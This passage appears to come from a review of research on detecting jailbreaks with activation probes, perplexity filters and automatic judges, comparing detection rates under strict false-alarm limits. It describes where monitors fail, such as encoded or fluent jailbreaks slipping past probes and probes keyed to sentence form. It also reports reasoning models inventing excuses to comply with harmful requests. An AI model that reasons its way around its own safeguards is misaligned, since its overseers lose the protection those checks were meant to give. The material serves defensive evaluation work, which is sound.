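At a 1% false-alarm limit, all the detectors catch far fewer attacks. The next table gives the average detection rate over the twelve families at limits of 1% and 5%.

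| Detector (1% / 5% limit) | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 13% / 57% | 17% / 74% | 16% / 61% | 37% / 55% |
| Linear probe | 36% / 71% | 42% / 68% | 29% / 51% | 19% / 40% |
| GradSafe | 22% / 70% | 20% / 65% | 18% / 35% | 21% / 41% |
| HiddenDetect | 8% / 49% | 1% / 9% | 1% / 9% | 27% / 53% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the linear probe on Llama-3 catches the most attacks, 41.6%. MTK has a higher average AUROC on that model (0.962 against 0.938) but catches only 17.4%, so someone choosing between the two by AUROC would pick the worse detector for this false-alarm rate.

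These averages are rough because a family of 19 prompts counts as much as one of 500, and the actual false-positive rates at the 1% limit ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. Tehabsim and colleagues also had to adapt HiddenDetect, as well as GradSafe for models other than Llama-2, and they warn against using the table to rank detectors.

The comparison was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. Optimised suffixes look like gibberish, so at the 1% false-alarm limit the filter caught every template-and-suffix attack on three models, though only a quarter of them on Vicuna. Averaged over all attack families, it caught at most 17%, because most other attacks are fluent text.

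### Changing the reference examples

MTK's score depends directly on which reference prompts it uses. At each layer, it finds the *k* harmless reference prompts with activations nearest to the new prompt's and computes their average rank among all the reference prompts:

$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of malicious reference prompts nearer than the *j*-th nearest harmless one. If k = 3 and the counts are 0, 1 and 4, then r = 2 + 5/3, or about 3.7. If no malicious prompt were nearer than the third-nearest harmless one, r would be 2. An anomaly detector then scores how unusual the sequence of ranks is across layers.

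An unusual sequence isn't necessarily malicious. The measure here counts how many malicious references are closer to a prompt than its nearest harmless reference. On three of the four models, template-and-suffix prompts have a lower count than ordinary harmless prompts, so they look more harmless by this measure.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts shaped like the template-and-suffix attack, then reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each figure in the table is an average over three reference sets, so the starting values differ from the single-run results above.

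| Detection at a 5% limit | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-and-suffix family, original references | 4% | 0.2% | 44% | 1% |
| Same family, control | 0% | 0.2% | 36% | 1% |
| Same family, references shaped like the attack | 71% | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| Other eleven families, original references | 61% | 79% | 47% | 56% |
| Other eleven families, references shaped like the attack | 56% | 73% | 10% | 49% |

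On three models, detection of the targeted family rose sharply, while detection of the other families fell by five to seven points. On Mistral, the new references lowered detection of the targeted family and the others. So a developer who adds examples of a newly discovered attack needs to retest every other family.

On Mistral, randomly redrawing the references while keeping the test prompts fixed made detection of the template-and-suffix family range from 0% to 100%, although the overall AUROC changed little. The random seeds supplied by MTK's developers also gave unusually good results, with an average AUROC that ranked first among about 50 runs on three models and second on Llama-2. Results from one published configuration are therefore likely to be somewhat optimistic.

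### Do probes detect harm or the style of a data set?

Thresholds and reference sets would matter less if the scores reflected only harmful intent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly learn surface patterns. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation at the final layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined Alpaca's harmless instructions with one collection of harmful prompts. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

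Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other collections, but the size of the fall depended on whether the prompts were harmful. It was 56 to 99 points on the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, and 4 to 21 points on the harmless prompts in Dolly. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained with BeaverTails prompts recognised 29% of HarmBench prompts and 42% of AdvBench prompts as harmful. The probes mostly classified unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

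The training data probably made this worse. The two harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe could do very well in training by recognising questions and then miss harmful instructions. The results use one fixed threshold, so they don't show how much of the collapse comes from poor ranking.

Wang and colleagues offer three further pieces of evidence. First, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar data. This shows that the test on this data is easy, but it doesn't show that the probes use the same cues.

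In a second, more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. The probes were right about only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts, which means they flagged most of them as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts, keeping the content harmless, accuracy in the reported cases recovered to between 83% and 100%. Many of the probes' decisions evidently depended on the form of the sentences.

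Third, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, so alarming words also affected the score.

This evidence reflects what the probes learned from these particular training sets, which did little to teach them to ignore sentence form. The activations may still contain information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and almost all the harmless ones.

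Training on many more data sets reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 data sets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary text and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes for its user. Each probe reads the last token of the user's message. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 for prompts from the same data sets, but 0.912 when each data set in turn was left out of training and used for testing. The AUROC fell by a similar amount on Gemma-3-27B (0.999 to 0.920) and by about twice as much on two small Qwen models.

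An AUROC of 0.912 is much better than the collapse in accuracy would suggest, so the scores still mostly rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. But results at a single threshold varied widely between held-out data sets. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench, 79% of WildJailbreak and 43% of HarmBench. It flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts and 17% of Enron emails.

One possible cause is that the data sets are easy to tell apart. A linear classifier can identify a prompt's data set from its activation 89% of the time, and 11 of the data sets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those the source determines the label. Fomin does not claim that this causes the whole gap, since removing 14 features that seemed specific to certain data sets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points.

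### When only the harmful prompts are disguised

A test can confuse a jailbreak's disguise with harm, as Luo and colleagues showed with base64 and two letter-substitution ciphers. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, their harmfulness score separated these from plain harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. The score may have been responding to the encoding, which could make its detection of hidden harm look fairly robust.

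But a statistic that uses no language model and only measures how varied a prompt's characters are scored 0.997 to 1.000 on the same comparison. It was at chance (0.513) on unencoded prompts, so it was detecting the encoding. When the researchers encoded the harmless prompts as well, their own score fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. The result was the same on four other models.

The threshold experiments compare twelve attack families with ordinary user messages, so, as with Doda's sequence model, some of the measured detection may come from recognising unusual text. A filter that blocked all encoded text might still be useful, but it would also block harmless encoded text.

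Milder changes reduced performance less. When Luo and colleagues applied them to both harmful and harmless prompts, the AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.858 for paraphrases, 0.802 for Chinese translations and 0.778 for French translations. It was 0.228 for Japanese translations, but they treat this result as an artefact because the translation software had made the prompts unusually alike. On WildJailbreak, the AUROC was 0.850.

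The scores became unreliable as probabilities faster than as rankings. The average gap between the predicted probability of harm and the actual share of harmful prompts rose from 4.5 percentage points on familiar data to 36.6 on WildJailbreak.

Linear classifiers using the same attention readings did as well as decision trees on familiar data, but they averaged 0.55 and 0.64 over the shifted data sets, compared with 0.75 for the trees.

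### Asking the model to classify the prompt

*Prompted to Discriminate* proposes a remedy that fits the finding that models can classify prompts well when asked. After the user's message, the software adds a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and the probe uses the activation at the end of that instruction. The software then discards the instruction and the model answers the original message, so the answer doesn't change. This adds little computation because the model doesn't have to process the user's message again.

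The researchers tested the method on nine data sets containing malicious prompts, leaving each out of training in turn. The average AUROC rose by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. Asking the model to label the input "A" or "B", with no meaning attached to either letter, raised AUROC about as much. A neutral instruction to read the message carefully raised it by less than a point on Gemma and Qwen and slightly lowered it on Llama. The improvement therefore seems to come from the classification format, not from mentioning malice.

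Naming the real categories did matter when the threshold allowed only 1% false positives. The table gives detection rates on held-out data sets at that limit.

| Data set | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with instruction | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (plain harmful requests) | 78% → 94% | 21% → 84% | 61% → 77% |
| HarmBench (plain harmful requests) | 24% → 45% | 17% → 62% | 31% → 47% |
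| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 18% → 43% | 8% → 35% | 12% → 19% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 5% → 32% | 2% → 4% | 15% → 0.5% |
| Average of all nine | 31% → 51% | 18% → 42% | 30% → 35% |

On Llama and Gemma, this small change brings a large improvement. But more than half of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak still get past the probe on every model, and the probe on Qwen almost stops detecting one data set. The "A" or "B" version lowered average detection on Llama by 8.4 points despite its better AUROC, so AUROC is again a misleading guide to detection under a strict false-alarm limit.

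The researchers also describe the gain as better ranking, not recalibration of the threshold. They measured it against one fixed pool of harmless prompts, so a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on that pool may not do so on a service's own traffic. They also don't claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness, because an instruction to classify is itself the kind of pattern that Wang and colleagues warn about.

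Standard methods for making classifiers work on new data sources have helped less. Fomin tried seven, including reweighting the training data and removing the directions that identify each data set. The methods changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the data-set directions raised accuracy on one collection of prompt injections by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, which suggests the directions also carry information about harm.

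### Combining a probe with a second check

Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high for blocking prompts automatically on a large service. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and a probe catches 40% of attacks. Out of a million prompts, the probe flags 400 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so about 96% of its alarms are false.

Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds. It accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to the language model, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, although the error bars are wide. They report that such a combination can outperform the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, informed by this work, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

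The arrangement reduces the harm from a badly placed threshold, since a prompt near the boundary gets a second check. It still misses any attack that scores below the lower threshold, and a whole family of attacks may do so. The researchers also found that both varied training data and a better probe design were necessary, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained only partly solved.

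A text classifier can complement a probe because the two miss different attacks. Fomin compared a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Guard at similar false-positive rates (3.7% and 3.0%). The probe caught more jailbreaks (59.5% versus 28.9%), but Llama Guard caught more plain harmful requests (97.4% versus 64.7%). Flagging a prompt when either detector does would catch more of both, but could raise the false-positive rate to as much as 6.7% on that data.

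All of these detection rates are for existing attack prompts, and attackers who optimise their prompts against a probe can evade it.

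## What limits a forecast made from the prompt alone?

Even a forecast that used all the information in a prompt's activations would not score perfectly. The judges that label the outcomes make mistakes, and a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Both problems lower the score of any forecast. A forecast made from the prompt alone also misses later changes, such as a model switching between refusing and complying while it reasons. Comparing it with a forecast made from the first words of the answer gives some idea of how much it misses.

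### How often judges disagree

Most outcome labels in this research come from automatic judges. The two judges that Luo and colleagues used, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3-14B, agreed only moderately on Llama's answers to wrapped requests (the kappa of 0.61 given earlier). They agreed less on the answers of Qwen2.5-7B (kappa 0.55) and Mistral-7B (0.39), and gave different labels to a third of Mistral's answers.

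The choice of judge can change how strong an attack looks. These are success rates for some of the stronger attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, according to each judge:

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Many random variations | 94% | 26% |
| Rewriting by a second model, one line of revisions | 52% | 7% |
| Agent that accumulates strategies | 38% | 14% |
| Automatically evolved template | 34% | 20% |
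| Many example exchanges placed before the request | 18% | 18% |

Several of the attack searches used Llama Guard to decide which prompts to keep. Such a search keeps prompts whose answers it wrongly judges harmful as well as prompts that work, so Llama Guard's rates are probably too high for those attacks.

Luo and colleagues also tried a third judge, Gemma-2-9B with the StrongREJECT scoring instructions. Agreement among all three judges, measured with Fleiss' kappa, an agreement measure for more than two judges, ranged from only 0.21 to 0.30 across attacks. This was partly because the third judge failed to recognise about 30% of plain refusals. Luo and colleagues left that judge out of their conclusions.

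Two judges can make the same mistake, so some researchers check labels by hand. Tehabsim and colleagues examined 40 answers that the HarmBench judge had marked as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. Kirch and colleagues trained their probes on labels from the same judge, so some answers they counted as successful jailbreaks may discuss a harmful topic without helping anyone cause harm. The share meeting the stricter standard may differ in their data, because their answers came from other models and attacks.

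Judges also disagree because they use different definitions of success. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria used in well-known attack studies. Some count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, some require a direct response to the prompt, and others require a violation of a company's usage policy. *JailMeter* itself requires a complete, clear and on-topic answer to the original question. A vague or half-finished answer would therefore succeed under some definitions and fail under others.

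*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 judges and metrics on more than 3,500 prompt-answer pairs. It scored each one on how well it ranked harmful answers above harmless ones, and the best reached 0.823 out of 1. Judges based on language models tended to overrate the harmfulness of empty agreement, such as an offer to help with nothing after it. Activations at the end of the prompt bear most directly on the answer's first words, so a probe could score well against such a judge by predicting only whether the answer will open agreeably.

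### The best score a perfect forecast could get

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two data sets. On 400 answers that included refusals, the most accurate judge, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT matched 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%.

The other data set is the 330 answers that Huang and colleagues collected, which exclude explicit refusals because most judges find those easy. Human annotators counted 73 of the 330 as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge was right about 85.5% of the answers, but only 64.7% of those it marked as successes were successes according to the annotators. Mu's percentages correspond to these counts:

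| | Judge marks success | Judge marks failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans mark success | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| Humans mark failure | 30 | 227 | 257 |

A forecast that matched the human label on all 330 answers would be right 55 + 227 = 282 times, or 85.5%, when scored against the judge's labels. Always predicting failure would be right 245 times, or 74%, so disagreement between the human and judge labels would remove most of the gap between a useless forecast and a perfect one.

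The AUROC falls too. The perfect forecast predicts success for 55 of the judge's 85 successes (65%) and for 18 of its 245 failures (7%). For a yes-or-no forecast, the AUROC is one half plus half the difference between these shares, or 0.79 here. A researcher who saw an AUROC of 0.79 on these labels could not tell that the forecast was perfect.

These 330 answers are harder to judge than a typical set, which would include many refusals. However, a probe can score above this limit by predicting the judge's mistakes. If those mistakes follow a pattern, such as marking every fictional answer as harmful, a probe trained on the judge's labels can learn the pattern and score higher without getting better at predicting harm.

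Human labels are also imperfect. Three people labelled each of the 400 answers, and their agreement was 0.823 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect). Each data set came from a team that had built one of the six judges. Huang and colleagues reported 97.3% accuracy for their own judge on the 330 answers in their data set. When Mu tested that judge with a different underlying language model, it did no better than JADES, which scored 95.2%.

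Label errors probably don't explain why successful attacks have lower harmfulness scores. Random errors unrelated to the score push the AUROC towards 0.5, so they would weaken this pattern rather than create it. On the matched wrapped requests, the outcome AUROC was 0.220 with either judge's labels.

### The same prompt can get different answers

A model that samples its answers can refuse a prompt once and comply with it a minute later. Each prompt therefore has a compliance rate, the share of answers that would be harmful if the model answered many times. If the rate is 30%, the best possible forecast from the prompt alone is a 30% chance that the next answer will be harmful.

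Luo and colleagues measured this variation by giving three models 100 harmful goals, each in plain and wrapped form, and sampling five answers to each prompt from each model, for 3,000 answers. The reversal on Llama held in each of the five draws. It also held when they compared the harmfulness score with each prompt's estimated compliance rate instead of a single outcome (AUROC 0.206).

Comparisons between models were less stable. With one greedy answer per prompt, the three models didn't all have the same outcome for 64% of the requests. Luo and colleagues then took fifteen sampled answers to each request, five from each model, and shuffled them among the models to remove any real difference between them. Single answers still disagreed for 54% of requests, so chance alone could account for about 85% of the original disagreement. The models differed clearly when each was judged by whether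 any of its five answers was harmful. They then disagreed on 81% of the requests, compared with 29% after shuffling.

To score a forecast against a compliance rate, researchers need enough answers per prompt to estimate that rate. Five are too few for many prompts, since a prompt with a true rate of 20% gets no harmful answer in five draws about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 100 draws per prompt, the standard error is at most five percentage points, but a test of 350 prompts then requires generating and judging 35,000 answers.

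They also need a score that rewards accurate probabilities. A common one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for harmful compliance and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For a prompt with compliance rate *q*, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the forecast's own error, and $q(1-q)$ is the part due to chance. If $q = 0.3$, a perfect forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, and a confident forecast of no compliance ($p = 0$) has 0.30. With a good estimate of $q$, a researcher can measure $(p-q)^2$ directly and avoid counting the 0.21 as forecast error.

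Randomness in the model's answers also limits the AUROC a forecast can reach. Suppose 500 jailbreaks each have a 10% chance of success and another 500 have a 50% chance. If the model answers each prompt once, about 50 prompts from the first group and 250 from the second succeed. A forecast that assigned every prompt its exact success rate would have an AUROC of only 0.74, because half the prompts in the 50% group fail and a few in the 10% group succeed. Some of the moderate AUROCs reported for predicting outcomes could therefore be closer to the best achievable score than they look, but checking this requires repeated answers to each prompt.

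The right outcome to forecast also depends on how the attacker works. Someone who can resend a prompt needs only one harmful answer. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing one, ten independent tries will produce at least one about 65% of the time. A service could therefore still be exposed even when a forecast is right that any single answer is unlikely to be harmful.

### What the first words of the answer add

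One way to estimate what a measurement made from the prompt alone misses is to repeat it a few words into the answer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park et al., 2026) does this with the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens. It defines the margin as the average score of words typical of compliance minus the average score of words typical of refusal, so a positive margin means that the model leans towards complying. The margin is cruder than a probe on activations, but it needs no training.

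They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against three kinds of attack: optimised suffixes, nested fiction and manipulation over several messages. Each of the twelve combinations had 60 harmful requests, for 720 in total. The models generated answers with greedy decoding, and Llama Guard 3 judged them. The table gives AUROCs for predicting which attacks succeeded.

| Where the margin is read | All 720 attempts together | Average of the 12 combinations |
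|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| First three answer tokens | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| First five answer tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Whole answer | 0.758 | 0.750 |

Waiting for five answer tokens raises the AUROC by 0.09 when all the attempts are ranked together. But success rates ranged from 5% to 80% across combinations of model and attack, so a reading can do well on the pooled data by reflecting which combination produced each attempt. Within a single combination, five tokens raise the AUROC by only 0.012 on average, so the margin at the end of the prompt already contains most of the predictive information in those tokens.

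The within-combination averages are rough because two combinations had only three successes each. Park, Park and colleagues also chose the direction of each ranking so that a larger value always meant better separation, which inflates the averages somewhat. In some combinations, such as optimised suffixes against Qwen, the margin was close to chance both at the end of the prompt (0.511) and after five tokens (0.550).

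Other measurements might improve more if taken after the answer begins. A classifier trained on 13 features of how the margin changed during the answer scored 0.826 on the pooled data. A check for refusal keywords scored only 0.748, which suggests that the judge's labels depend on much more than whether the answer contains an explicit refusal.

The early signal also responds to the attack wrapper around a request. Park, Park and colleagues built a rule that stops an answer unless refusal words outweigh compliance words within the first five tokens. It reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but it also stopped 46% of harmless requests in the same wrappers. A version that also required a warning sign at the end of the prompt stopped 12.6% of those harmless requests.

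There is less evidence from activations. Han and colleagues found that their compliance probe improved when it read the first few answer tokens, and Chua and colleagues found that some harm shows up only once the answer has begun. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that a probe on the first answer tokens stopped attacks that force the opening of the answer, but Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and now says the experimental results are unsupported.

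### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before they answer, so the outcome has much more room to change after the prompt than it does in an ordinary chat model.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe models whose own reasoning leads them to comply with harmful requests. They tested open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak wrapper. The original chat models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After further training on harmless subjects such as mathematics and code, the rate rose to between 60% and 95%. In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, the chain of thought contained an excuse the user never offered, such as assuming that the request was for research or fiction.

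In more than 85% of the cases with an invented excuse, the model had still correctly stated in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. The models also classified 95% to 99% of the requests correctly when Yong and Bach asked them to label each one safe or unsafe. A detector of harmful intent would therefore flag nearly all of these requests and give little idea of which ones the model would answer.

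Measuring compliance at the prompt might work better. Yong and Bach extracted a direction that separates compliant replies from refusals, then projected the activation at the last prompt token onto it. The projection was strongly positive for one reasoning model, s1.1-7B, and strongly negative for the chat model it was built from, so the reasoning model's tendency to comply was visible before it had written any excuse. This comparison shows that the two models differ on average, but not that the projection can predict which requests a single model will answer.

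The reasoning itself also seems to affect whether a model complies. As the excuses appeared in the chain of thought, the model's activations came to represent the request as less harmful and to lean further towards compliance. When Yong and Bach added the harmfulness signal back after an excuse, refusals returned. A version of s1.1-7B trained with just 50 added examples of reasoning about safety refused more than 95% of harmful requests. The problem therefore reflects how developers trained these models and need not affect all reasoning models.

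Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how well activations during a model's reasoning predict its answer in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and labelled the answer with the benchmark's own judge. Their linear probe read the activation at the end of each sentence. All the requests were harmful, so the probe couldn't succeed by separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

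On s1.1-7B, the probe predicted safe answers with an F1 score of 69 to 74 out of 100 on three benchmarks. (F1 combines the share of safe answers found with the share of "safe" predictions that are correct.) The best method that read only the reasoning text scored between 52 and 65. The probe also beat graduate students on a test of 60 examples. After 20 sentences of reasoning, it could predict the model's answer as many as 50 sentences ahead.

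The probe's advantage over a text classifier was smaller on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probe still had a higher F1 on both, but on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, the text classifier matched it on one model (both scored 53) and beat it on the other (61 to 54). Part of the probe's lead may therefore come from a better-placed threshold.

There is also evidence that reasoning often changes the outcome very little. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that the first reasoning token already predicts the final outcome well in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Separate probes trained at 20 positions across the prompt found a weak signal through most of it and a sharp rise near the end. In these models, the end of the prompt is therefore a good place to look for a coming refusal, well before the answer begins.

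The researchers also tested how much the reasoning could change the outcome. They cut each chain of thought partway through and generated eight answers from that point. They measured the remaining uncertainty as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of those answers that were refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the answers agree. With only the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2. For comparison, a 95-to-5 split gives about 0.19.

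This shows that the outcome is mostly settled early in the reasoning, but not that it is settled before the reasoning starts. Two chains of thought for the same prompt could start differently and lead to different answers, and this measure would still be low. A better test of forecasting from the prompt compares 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The most common outcome was the same in both cases for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful.

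A forecast of what the model would do without reasoning would still usually be right, but reasoning would switch the outcome between refusal and compliance on up to 30% of prompts. Three of the models became more compliant with reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more. A vote of four classifiers determined whether each answer counted as refusal or compliance, which doesn't establish that the compliant answers to harmful requests were useful to an attacker.

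Longer reasoning can weaken the signal that a forecast made from the prompt relies on. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that in Qwen3-14B, the refusal signal for harmful requests shrank as the reasoning grew longer, while the signal for harmless requests changed little. Because the length of the reasoning isn't known when the prompt is read, a monitor for reasoning models may need to repeat its measurement as the model reasons.

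### Little evidence from the largest models

Almost all the forecasts of outcomes come from open-weight models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't read the activations of commercial models. Kramár and colleagues, the main exception, had access to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they measured how well probes detect harmful requests, not how well they predict Gemini's answers. Hoffend's readings from Llama-3.1-70B didn't include outcomes either.

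The reasoning results cover a similar range of model sizes. Chan and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest of the four models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* has about 20 billion. Within that range, training seems to matter at least as much as size, since small and medium-sized models that refused nearly all harmful requests answered most of them after the same kind of reasoning training.

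Better-defended models would also be harder to test. If jailbreaks succeed 1% of the time, a researcher needs about 10,000 attempts to collect 100 successes, and many more to study each attack family separately. The labels must also be reliable. If a judge found every success but wrongly marked 2% of failures as successes, it would report 298 successes in 10,000 attempts, of which only 100 would be real.
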